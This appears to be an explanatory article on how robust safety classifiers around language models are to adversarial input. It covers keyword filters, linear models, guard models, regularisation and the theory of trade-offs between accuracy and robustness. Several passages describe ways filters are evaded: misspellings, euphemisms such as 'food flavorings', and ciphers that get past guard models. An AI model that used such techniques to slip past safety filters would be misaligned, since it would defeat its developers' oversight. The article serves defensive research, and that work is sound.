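# Adversarial robustness of safety classifiers: simple models compared with complex ones

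## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A safety classifier, also called a filter, is a model that labels text or other input as harmful or harmless so that a system can block or flag it. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, place these classifiers around the main model to keep it from helping with harmful tasks such as making weapons or malware. Some users reword their requests to avoid being blocked or flagged. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that its labels stay correct when people deliberately alter the input to fool it.

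The question of whether simple or complex models hold up better under such alteration goes back to work on image recognition in 2013 and 2014. It matters for computing use as well as safety. A keyword list needs almost no computing power, whereas OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning by large models had taken up to 16 percent of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

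Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If the classifiers block a question about virology, a weaker model may answer it instead, but neither model answers an attempt to extract Fable's reasoning.

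### Where the filter sits

A filter can examine the prompt, the answer, or both together. A prompt filter runs before the main model does any computation, but it can use only the request. An answer filter examines the text that would do the harm. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards), also describes filters that use the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes between prompt and answer. These filters require access to the activations, which outsiders to a closed model lack.

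Classifiers that judge the prompt and the answer separately can miss harm that is clear only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got the main model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The team, at Anthropic, replaced separate prompt and answer filters with a single exchange classifier that scores the answer in light of the prompt. Human testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. That is about half the rate, though the ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 2 finds. The new design also used a larger model to judge answers, which may explain some of the improvement.

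### Score and threshold

Most learned filters first produce a score, usually an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts when the score passes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer filter that does this while the text streams to the user. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the stream as soon as that estimate passes the threshold.

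A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs by the false-alarm rate, adjusting it until the exchange classifier refused 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges. They also built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Because the first classifier only refers cases to the second, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In their system, it referred about 10 percent of traffic.

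Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a strict boundary blocks as a precaution, and it gave Fable 5 a wider margin for cybersecurity than earlier models had. A developer can also redraw the boundary rather than make it stricter or looser. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it on new data, and cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flags harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't report how often it misses them.

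### From keyword lists to large models

The simplest filter in common use is a list. A program searches the text for banned words, or for patterns such as "ten digits in a row", and blocks on a match. It learns nothing from data. Logistic regression does. It counts the words or short character sequences in a text, collects the counts in a vector $x$, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up:

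$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A word with a positive weight raises the score wherever it appears, and no word can change another's weight. A decision tree, by contrast, is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, so the presence of one word can determine whether another matters. Wang and colleagues list random forests and boosted trees, two ways of combining many trees, among published jailbreak detectors.

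A linear probe applies the logistic regression formula to a large model's activations instead of word counts. Anthropic's newer design screens all traffic with one because it takes very little compute to run. Small fine-tuned encoders are networks with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which developers first train on general text and then adjust on labelled examples. *PLLuM* (2025), an account of a family of Polish language models, describes three such encoders, one each for harmful, erotic and aggressive text. The first learned from about 683,000 examples. The same product also has a keyword engine and can prompt the main model to revise its answer or refuse, so it covers much of the range from simple to complex classifiers.

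Guard models are language models that developers fine-tune or prompt to serve as safety classifiers for another model. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tests fifteen of them, with between 1.5 and 9.2 billion parameters. Some larger classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20 and 120 billion parameters), take a written policy along with the text and reason about both before giving a label.

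Larger models in this range are not reliably more accurate, even on unaltered text. On a moderation test set from 2022, OpenAI measured an F1 score (which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful) of 82.9 percent for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and 79.8 percent for gpt-5-thinking, its larger general-purpose model. On another set, ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher. OpenAI also observed that conventional classifiers can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard when trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples.

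### What "simple" can mean

A "simple" model often means one with few parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. All of them were adapted language models, so the small ones are small versions of a complex design. Parameter count is a rough measure of capacity, the range of functions a model can represent.

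Theorists tend to define simplicity by the class of functions a model belongs to. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses linear threshold functions as its simple models. These give one label when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds zero and the other label otherwise. A model can be simple in this sense and still be large. For example, a logistic regression over all the five-character sequences in a large body of text is linear but can have hundreds of thousands of weights.

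A filter can also be simple in the features it uses. If it ignores capital letters and punctuation, an attacker gains nothing by changing them. Nakkiran gives an example where coarse features and a simple function class conflict. Each input is a long list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Slightly more than half tend to agree with the true label, so adding them up gives an accurate linear rule. But an attacker who may shift every number by up to one half can overturn the sum, because many small shifts in the same direction add up. Rounding each number back to +1 or −1 before adding cancels the attack. The rounded rule uses coarser features, but it is no longer linear in the original input.

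Regularisation is a penalty or constraint in training that favours simpler functions without changing the number of parameters or the kind of model. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained the same linear classifier of handwritten digits with three strengths of penalty on large weights. The average distortion needed to make the classifier fail on every training image rose from 0.062 with the weakest penalty to 0.14 with the strongest, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The error rate on unaltered test digits also rose, from 7.4 to 20 percent.

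Some filters output a yes or no, while the guard model MD-Judge learned from a scheme of 66 categories of harm. The coverage of the categories matters as much as their number. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited four training-data filters and three guard models, and found that the filters, one of them a plain word blocklist, missed much of what the guard models flagged on privacy, intellectual property and politics. Such gaps probably reflect what each tool's makers set out to catch, and they occur even without an attacker.

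Whether a linear probe counts as simple depends on whether the network it reads from is considered part of the classifier. The probe itself computes a single weighted sum, but the numbers it adds up come from a network that may have billions of parameters.

### How to measure robustness

Suppose a safety classifier blocks any message containing "pick a lock". It blocks *How do I pick a lock on my neighbour's door?* but misses *How do I p1ck a l0ck on my neighbour's door?* The misspelled request is an adversarial input, one deliberately altered to make the classifier err without changing the meaning. The classifier also blocks *Help me pick a lock for my shed*, which is a false positive because the person wants to choose a lock to buy.

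Any claim of robustness depends on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. Howe and colleagues ran a white-box attack, in which the attacker could add ten tokens to the end of a text and knew the classifier's internals well enough to calculate which tokens would best fool it. They also ran a weaker attack, in which the attacker added ten random tokens and kept drawing new ones until the classifier was fooled or the budget ran out. A classifier that withstands the weaker attack might still fail against the stronger one.

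For the exact definitions, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the distribution from which inputs come. The standard loss is the share of unaltered inputs that $f$ gets wrong:

$$L_{\text{std}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. Clean accuracy is one minus this loss. Now write $A(x)$ for the set of versions of $x$ that the threat model allows, with $x$ itself among them. The adversarial loss counts an input as wrong if even one version fools the classifier:

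$$L_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial loss. Nakkiran gives the formula for numerical inputs, where $A(x)$ contains every $x+\Delta$ that changes each coordinate by at most a fixed $\varepsilon$. For text, $A(x)$ might contain every version of $x$ with one typo in each key word. Because the label $y$ stays fixed, $A(x)$ can include only changes that don't alter the correct answer. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a random sample for most of their tasks.

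Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. It equals $(c-r)/c$, where $c$ is clean accuracy and $r$ is robust accuracy. A filter that is right on 95 percent of clean inputs and on 57 percent after the worst alteration has an attack success rate of 40 percent.

Howe and colleagues use that definition, but others differ. Wang and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the guarded model also produces the harmful answer, and Bassani and Sanchez report the share of all altered dangerous prompts that a guard misses. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed 28 of 100 dangerous prompts as written, and 48 when the attacker could choose the most damaging kind of typo for each. If it still missed the original 28, the typos defeated it on 20 of the 72 prompts it had first caught, so the attack success rate is 28 percent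 by Howe and colleagues' definition instead of 48 percent.

The false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags, should be reported with any such figure, since a filter that flags everything never misses a disguised request. Bassani and Sanchez found a milder form of this problem in IBM's Granite Guardian models, which missed hardly any misspelled dangerous prompts but often flagged misspelled harmless ones.

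### Two opposed intuitions

Simple models seem intuitively more robust, because a complex model can draw an intricate boundary between harmful and harmless inputs, with irregularities where it had few training examples, and a patient attacker can search for these. This picture comes largely from Szegedy and colleagues, who found that calculated changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, made deep networks misclassify it. They described the altered images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recalls that early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with too little regularisation. The paper rejects that explanation, but the intuition has persisted. Guard models that can follow instructions give it further support,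 because they may follow an attacker's instructions, which a keyword list can't do.

It is also intuitive that a more complex classifier could be more robust. A keyword list containing "lock" misses "l0ck" until somebody adds that spelling, and every new misspelling has to be added too. A model with broad knowledge of language may recognise the request even when it is misspelled, paraphrased or translated. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that gives different training points different labels and stays constant near each point, which a shallow linear model cannot do. They added that ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function, so it may never do so.

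How well a filter needs to understand text depends on the language model it guards. Bassani and Sanchez found that dangerous requests in cipher reliably got past all fifteen models they tested, although general-purpose language models can decode such text. So even a filter with eight billion parameters can be worse at decoding text than the model it guards. Disguising text can also make the guarded model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues put a set of hard science questions to Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one and 32 percent under the other. A filter therefore benefits most from being able to decode the disguises that still let the guarded model give a useful answer.

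## Why can a linear classifier be fooled, and what does regularisation change?

For a linear classifier, testers can calculate the most damaging change to an input, provided the size of the change has a numerical limit. With other classifiers, they usually have to search for that change and may miss it. The calculation shows which weights an attacker can exploit, and why a penalty on the weights can help against one kind of change but do almost nothing against another.

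### The attacker's best move

A linear classifier gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)=w^\top x+b$, which logistic regression converts into a probability. Here, the classifier labels an input harmful when its score is above zero. The inputs that score exactly zero form a flat decision boundary, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three.

The score changes fastest when the input moves in the direction of $w$. A move of length $t$ in that direction changes the score by $t\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The shortest move that takes the score to zero therefore has length

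$$\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

This is the distance to the boundary when straight-line length measures the attacker's changes. Other threat models limit the change differently, for example by capping the change to each feature. Let $\delta$ be the change, and suppose that its size $\|\delta\|$, in whatever norm the threat model uses, can be at most $\varepsilon$. The score then shifts by $w^\top\delta$, and the largest possible shift is

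$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

The dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, is the largest shift in the classifier's score that a change of size 1 can produce. If each feature may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker moves every feature by the full amount, each in whichever direction does harm, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. If the sizes of the changes may total at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight, $\|w\|_\infty$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

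Write $y=+1$ for a harmful input and $y=-1$ for a harmless one. The classifier keeps the correct label under every allowed change exactly when

$$y\,(w^\top x+b)>\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

The left side is the margin, which is how far the score is on the correct side of zero. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test. For text, the test can underestimate robustness, because word counts change in whole steps and an attacker can't make every change the budget allows.

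### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why images that look almost unchanged can fool a classifier. If there are $n$ features and the weights have an average absolute size of $m$, an attacker who can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon mn$. With enough features, small changes can therefore add up to a large shift. They tested a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s and got 1.6 percent of ordinary images wrong. Moving every pixel by 0.25, on a scale of 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the classifier's error raised this to 99 percent, although people can still read such images.

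Random changes of the same size do much less damage because they mostly cancel. These images have 784 pixels. If the weights are equal in size and each pixel moves up or down at random, the score typically shifts by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/28 of the worst case. So a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail against a calculated change. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same in neural networks. Networks trained on randomly noisy images misclassified 86 to 90 percent of images with calculated changes, about as many as a network trained without noise. A network trained on calculated changes misclassified 18 percent.

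Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, argue that small changes fool a classifier because its boundary lies close to the data, not because it has many features. This is compatible with the explanation based on the number of features, because the effect of that number depends on the size of the unaltered score. Suppose every feature is +1 or −1 and every weight is $m$. If the features point towards the correct label about as often as away from it, they mostly cancel, and the score is around $m\sqrt{n}$. A change of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ per feature can then reverse its sign, which is 0.1 with 100 features and 0.01 with 10,000. If every feature points towards the correct label, the score is $mn$, and the attacker has to change each feature by 1, however many there are. Nakkiran's inputs, whose features agree with the label slightly more often than not, lie between these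 cases. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that small changes can succeed when the score is much smaller than the norm of the weights, so having many features is dangerous mainly for a classifier that relies on many weak signals.

### Two filters with the same Euclidean norm

Suppose two filters each look for the same 100 words. The even filter gives every word a weight of 0.1. The single-word filter gives one word a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Both sets of weights have a Euclidean norm of 1, so a penalty on that norm is the same for both. The table shows the most an attacker can lower each score.

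| What the attacker may change | Even filter | Single-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by up to 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One feature, from 1 to 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All features, with a total Euclidean length of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a harmful text scores 0.45 under both filters. Small changes to every feature get it past only the even filter. Removing one word gets it past the single-word filter, but the attacker must remove five to get it past the even filter. An attacker with the Euclidean budget can get it past both filters.

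The penalty should therefore use the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. A penalty on $\|w\|_1$ guards against small changes to every feature, which are a more natural threat for pixels than for word counts. It also tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which leaves the filter dependent on a few words. A penalty on $\|w\|_\infty$ limits the largest weight, so training spreads the weight over many words and the attacker has to alter more of them. People who disguise a request usually alter only a few telling words, because every change takes effort and may obscure the meaning, so this second penalty is probably the better match for a filter that counts words.

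Spreading the weight helps less when the features overlap. In a filter that counts five-character sequences, replacing one letter in the middle of a phrase removes up to five sequences, which may seem like separate clues but all contain that letter.

### Regularisation as training against an attacker

The link between penalties and attacks is exact for the support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier. An SVM minimises

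$$c\,\|w\|+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)$$

The first term is the penalty, with strength $c$. The second is the hinge loss, summed over the $m$ training examples. It is zero for an example with a margin of at least 1 and grows steadily as the margin shrinks below that. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this sum equals the worst hinge loss that an attacker could cause by altering the training examples, if the sizes of all the alterations together can't exceed $c$:

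$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_*\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w^\top (x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)$$

The dual of the penalty norm measures the size of the alterations, as in the two filters above. Training a regularised SVM therefore already means training against an attacker, and the choice of penalty norm determines how that attacker's alterations are measured.

One unit of alteration can raise the hinge loss by at most $\|w\|$, so alterations totalling $c$ can raise it by at most $c\|w\|$. The attacker can reach that maximum by putting all the alteration into one example that the classifier already gets wrong, since its loss rises with any further push in the wrong direction. The theorem therefore requires training data that no linear classifier can label perfectly. If one can, as is often the case when a filter has more features than training examples, the regularised objective is only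 an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

All the training examples also share the budget $c$. With 10,000 examples and a budget of 10, the average example can move by only 0.001. Xu and colleagues consider a separate full budget for each example too pessimistic, which is reasonable for random noise, since it rarely affects every example in the worst way at once. But people trying to get past a safety filter act separately, and each can put full effort into one request. The theorem shows which penalty matches which attack, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter trained with an ordinary penalty will withstand determined users.

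Xu and colleagues also point out that using a Euclidean penalty means assuming that alterations are equally large in every direction, and they advise studying how the data vary before choosing a norm. They suggest, for example, splitting the training set in half and treating one half as an altered copy of the other. For a safety filter, plain requests paired with their disguised versions would probably be more informative.

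Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what happens when every example does get its own budget. If the attacker can move each feature by $\varepsilon$, training a logistic regression on the worst alterations means minimising the average of

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)$$

Adversarial training of a linear classifier resembles adding a penalty on $\|w\|_1$, except that the norm is inside the loss. Once an example has a large margin, its loss is close to zero and the norm hardly matters for that example. An ordinary penalty is outside the loss, so it applies however large the margins are. The paper found that this made a practical difference in neural networks for handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$, but a penalty on the first layer's weights was already too strong at a coefficient of 0.0025, where the network stayed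 above 5 percent error on its own training data. Weaker penalties let it train but brought no benefit. The paper's explanation is that the penalty overestimates what an attacker can do to a deep network. It adds that if a model already fits its data poorly, adversarial training will make the fit worse.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) concludes the opposite, that weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) is sounder overall than adversarial training. It argues that in a linear model adversarial training amounts to moving the data towards the wrong side of the boundary, while weight decay changes how sharply the loss separates errors from near misses. It also finds that the two can complement each other when the alterations are small.

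### Small weights and small margins

A small weight norm does not by itself make a linear classifier robust. If all the weights and the constant shrink to a tenth of their size, every margin and the largest shift an attacker can cause in the score also shrink to a tenth. The classifier gives the same labels, and the same alterations fool it. Tanay and Griffin write the score as $\|w\|_2$ times the true distance to the boundary, so the norm by itself only sets the score's scale.

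Regularisation helps because it changes the direction of the weights during training. Tanay and Griffin explain how by looking at the loss at both extremes. When the norm is large, the hinge loss penalises almost nothing except misclassified examples, so training concentrates on getting those few right. When the norm is small, every example contributes to the loss in proportion to its distance, and training pushes the boundary as far as it can from the data as a whole. If the two classes are equally large, the average distance from the boundary, counting misclassified examples as negative, is

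$$\tfrac12\,\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average inputs of the two classes, and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the line that joins these averages. A strong penalty brings $\theta$ towards zero. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilts to fit a few difficult training examples, which reduces the average distance from the inputs to the boundary.

They trained SVMs on every pair of handwritten digits at 81 penalty strengths. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, while average distance was greatest with a strong one. Error on new images was lowest at an intermediate strength. Strengthening the penalty up to that point improved both ordinary accuracy and average distance, but strengthening it further increased the distance and reduced accuracy. The linear digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues lost accuracy as they became harder to fool,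 so they were probably past that point.

With extreme penalties, the SVMs made very many errors even on their training data. One reason is that the average distance doesn't depend on the constant $b$, so training did little to put the boundary in the right place between the classes. The operator of a safety filter sets the threshold separately and could correct some of this. But no threshold can fix a classifier whose weights have all shrunk to zero, because it gives every input the same score. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that the most stable function is a constant one, which is useless for prediction. Yet a filter that labels every request harmless will have high clean accuracy if harmful requests are rare, and no alteration to a request will change its answer.

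Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, separate these effects by splitting the adversarial loss into the ordinary error rate and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until someone alters them. They derived both for adversarially trained linear classifiers on idealised random data with very many features. Their formula for the boundary error multiplies the attacker's budget by the ratio of the weights' dual norm to their Euclidean norm, which stays the same when all the weights shrink together. Their calculations also support matching the penalty to the attack, because penalising the dual norm can make a classifier significantly more robust and accurate than other penalties do. The choice of penalty matters more when the alterations are large and training data are scarce.

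### Evenly spread weights in malware and spam filters

The best-documented test of this idea comes from malware detection, where attackers also want harmful items to pass as harmless. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues studied Drebin, a linear SVM that flags malicious Android apps. Its features record whether an app contains items such as a permission request or a network address. The team kept the 10,000 most informative features and trained a second version in which no weight could exceed a fixed limit. The limit has much the same effect as a penalty on $\|w\|_\infty$.

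They then simulated an attacker who knew all the weights and changed the most useful features first. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of harmless apps raised an alarm, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60 percent after two changed features. The version with limited weights took fifteen changes to fall that far. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in the limited one, so a single change could do five times as much damage to the standard version.

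The limit barely reduced accuracy on unaltered apps. The most accurate classifier in the comparison, which averaged many SVMs, detected more than 96 percent of the malware at the same false positive rate, and both the standard and the limited version were only slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered apps therefore revealed almost nothing about how differently the two versions performed under attack. Tests with a commercial program that scrambles an app's code without targeting any detector revealed little more, since detection stayed at 90 percent or above.

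The limit also changed the attack. Against the standard SVM, the most useful changes included adding features that made an app look harmless. The limited version allowed smaller weights for signs of harmlessness than for signs of malice, and attacks on it mostly removed features instead. (Banning negative weights would give a monotone classifier, whose score no added feature can lower.) With enough changes, though, the malware had almost the same features as harmless apps, and Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method could then separate the two. Regularisation can't fix this, because the problem is the choice of features.

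A companion study tried the same idea on text. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, trained spam filters on the presence or absence of 200 words, using the same hinge loss with five different penalties. The simulated spammer added or removed a few words. The filter with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most gradually, as the theory predicts. The team measured how evenly a filter spreads its weights by

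$$E=\frac{\|w\|_1}{n\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. It equals 1 for the even filter in the earlier example and 0.01 for the single-word filter. Evenness wasn't a reliable guide to security in every case. On malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add features, one classifier was more secure than the standard SVM despite a lower value of $E$.

A filter with evenly spread weights runs slower than one with many zero weights, and its decisions are harder to explain. The same study found a compromise by penalising a mixture of $\|w\|_1$ and $\|w\|_\infty$, which gave reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights. The spam experiment used only 500 training messages and assumed a spammer who changes as few words as possible. Evenly spread weights help much less against someone who changes most of the words, which a language model can now do easily.

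### Input gradients in other models

For a classifier that isn't linear, the input gradient plays the part of the weights. It lists how fast the loss $\ell$ changes as each input feature changes, and it differs from input to input. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use it to estimate how much an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss:

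$$\Delta\ell\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$$

The estimate is accurate when the change to the input is small or the function is nearly linear over that distance. A strongly regularised model tends to have smaller gradients because its output varies more smoothly.

To test this, they trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of several classifiers, including linear and curved SVMs, logistic regression and small neural networks. They chose settings that gave similar accuracy on clean data. On handwritten digits, the strongly regularised version of each classifier always had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack than the weakly regularised one. The results for Android malware showed the same pattern.

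Gradient size indicates which model is easier to fool only when the models are of the same kind. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all, but it wasn't the easiest to fool, and the nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than the linear ones. Making a given model smoother therefore helped, but replacing it with a simpler kind of model often didn't.

The robustness of random forests also depends on the kind of alteration. On the digits, small changes to nearly every pixel fooled them easily. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware, where the attacker changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust because those changes rarely affected all the trees.

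A stricter approach limits the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can be magnified in the output. For a linear score, this is the dual norm of the weights. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two small networks that both labelled 45 percent of a set of photographs correctly. One had a guaranteed limit of 15.2. The other was trained with ordinary weight decay, and the best available limit for it was 7,618.8. The network with the lower limit kept more of its accuracy as alterations to the images grew, although it gave the correct answer less confidence on unaltered images. Ordinary weight decay had left much room for improvement, at least on images.

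### Regularisation in recent text classifiers

Text is harder to protect in this way because words can't change by tiny amounts. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) tested several defences on BERT, an encoder model that many text classifiers use. The table shows attack success rates on tweets that journalists had labelled as rumour or not rumour. In the mixed attack, a program identified the most influential parts of the text and altered them in several ways.

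| Defence | Misspelling | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Penalty on sensitivity to input changes | 57% | 59% | 52% | 73% |
| Penalty that gives synonyms similar internal representations | 44% | 44% | 47% | 65% |
| Penalty on different outputs for original and altered text | 45% | 42% | 38% | 57% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
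| A language model cleans up the text first | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |

The penalty on sensitivity, which is the method most similar to those used for images and malware, had almost no effect on three of the attacks and made the rephrasing attack more successful. Results varied by about 3 to 5 percentage points between repeated runs, so the penalty's small gain against the mixed attack may be due to chance. According to the paper, such penalties suit text less well than images because text is discrete.

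Penalties designed for language did better. Teaching the model to represent synonyms alike reduced the success of synonym attacks by about 14 points. It also helped against misspellings, although the paper calls such penalties useless there. It didn't help against rephrasing. The most effective penalty compared the model's outputs on original and altered texts, so the developers needed examples of the alterations in advance. The paper warns that any penalty can reduce accuracy on clean text if it is too strong.

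Cleaning up the text with a language model worked far better than any of the penalties, even though BERT itself stayed the same. The cleanup removes the disguise before the text reaches the classifier, which a penalty on the classifier's weights can't do. However, it makes the whole system more complex and requires an extra run of a large model for every text.

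## Does theory favour simple classifiers or complex ones?

Theorists have constructed some tasks on which no simple classifier is both accurate and robust, and others on which a simple classifier is the best possible defence. The results differ mainly because they assume different things about the data, the attacker and the training labels. On tasks of the first kind, regularisation cannot make a simple classifier both accurate and robust, because it can only choose among the functions that the classifier's design allows.

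Nakkiran lists three possible reasons why developers find it easy to train accurate classifiers but hard to train robust ones. Robust training may need more data, more computation or a more complex classifier. Nakkiran's two constructions prove that a robust classifier sometimes has to be more complex, however much data and computation the developer has.

### A task on which accurate linear rules fail

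The first construction is the earlier example of a long list of +1s and −1s, each of which independently agrees with the label with probability 0.51. Adding up the list gives an accurate linear rule, and rounding cancels the attack on that rule.

If there are 40,000 numbers, and each agreement counts as +1 and each disagreement as −1, the average total is 40,000 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 800, with a standard deviation of about √40,000 = 200. The rule errs only when the total falls at least four standard deviations below average, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker who changes every number by 0.05 can shift the total by 2,000, which lowers the average from 800 to −1,200. The rule is then right only if the total started above 2,000, six standard deviations above average, which happens for about one input in a billion. Random changes of up to 0.05 to each number would typically move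 the total by only about 6.

Different weights don't solve the problem. By the worst-case formula for linear classifiers, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ per number can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, while the average margin is at most $0.02\,\|w\|_1$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.02, the average margin under attack is negative for every choice of weights. (The paper gives the average agreement per number as 0.01 instead of 0.02. The slip changes the budget at which the theorem starts to apply, but not the conclusion.)

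Some linear rules do resist the attack, but they are nearly useless. A rule that reads a single number is right 51 percent of the time, and no change smaller than 1 affects it. A rule that adds up three numbers is right 51.5 percent of the time. If the attacker can change each number by 0.5, however, it survives only when all three agree with the label, which happens 13 percent of the time. Nakkiran proves a general version of this trade-off for rules that add up any chosen subset of the numbers with equal weights:

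$$L_{\text{adv}}(f)+L_{\text{std}}(f)^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

The exponent $\gamma$ depends on the attacker's budget but not on the length of the list. The proof considers a rule that uses $k$ numbers. Its clean error is at least $0.49^k$, the chance that all $k$ are misleading. Its robust accuracy also shrinks exponentially in $k$, so a rule with a tiny clean error must have a tiny robust accuracy too. For a budget of 0.5, $\gamma$ is about 0.16, and a rule with a clean error of one in a million has a robust accuracy of at most 11 percent.

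Rounding every number to +1 or −1 before adding removes the trade-off. The rounded rule errs 3 times in 100,000 with or without the attack. Nakkiran therefore suggests that the trade-off developers see in practice between accuracy and robustness may come from the classifiers they use rather than from the tasks. But rounding is a simple operation, and it works only because the original numbers take just two values. Nakkiran acknowledges this and gives a second construction in which no similarly simple step works.

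### A task on which robustness takes exponentially more computation

In this example, a function $g$ assigns the label 0 or 1 to each list $z$ of $n$ random bits. The function is so irregular that no fast program can predict $g(z)$ from $z$ noticeably better than by guessing. The classifier receives $z$ and one extra number, $\varepsilon g(z)$, and has to output $g(z)$.

Without an attacker, the task is trivial, because the extra number reveals the label. An attacker who can change each entry by $\varepsilon$ can erase that number. A small change can't turn a 0 into a 1, so the bits in $z$ survive, but the classifier now has to compute $g$ itself. If $g$ is a random function, this essentially means looking up the answer in a table, and for 100 bits the table has about $10^{30}$ entries. Any classifier that runs in less than exponential time is wrong on almost half of all inputs under attack,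 although a perfectly robust classifier exists. The formal version spreads the information about the label over many entries, so that no single entry stands out and random noise doesn't destroy the information.

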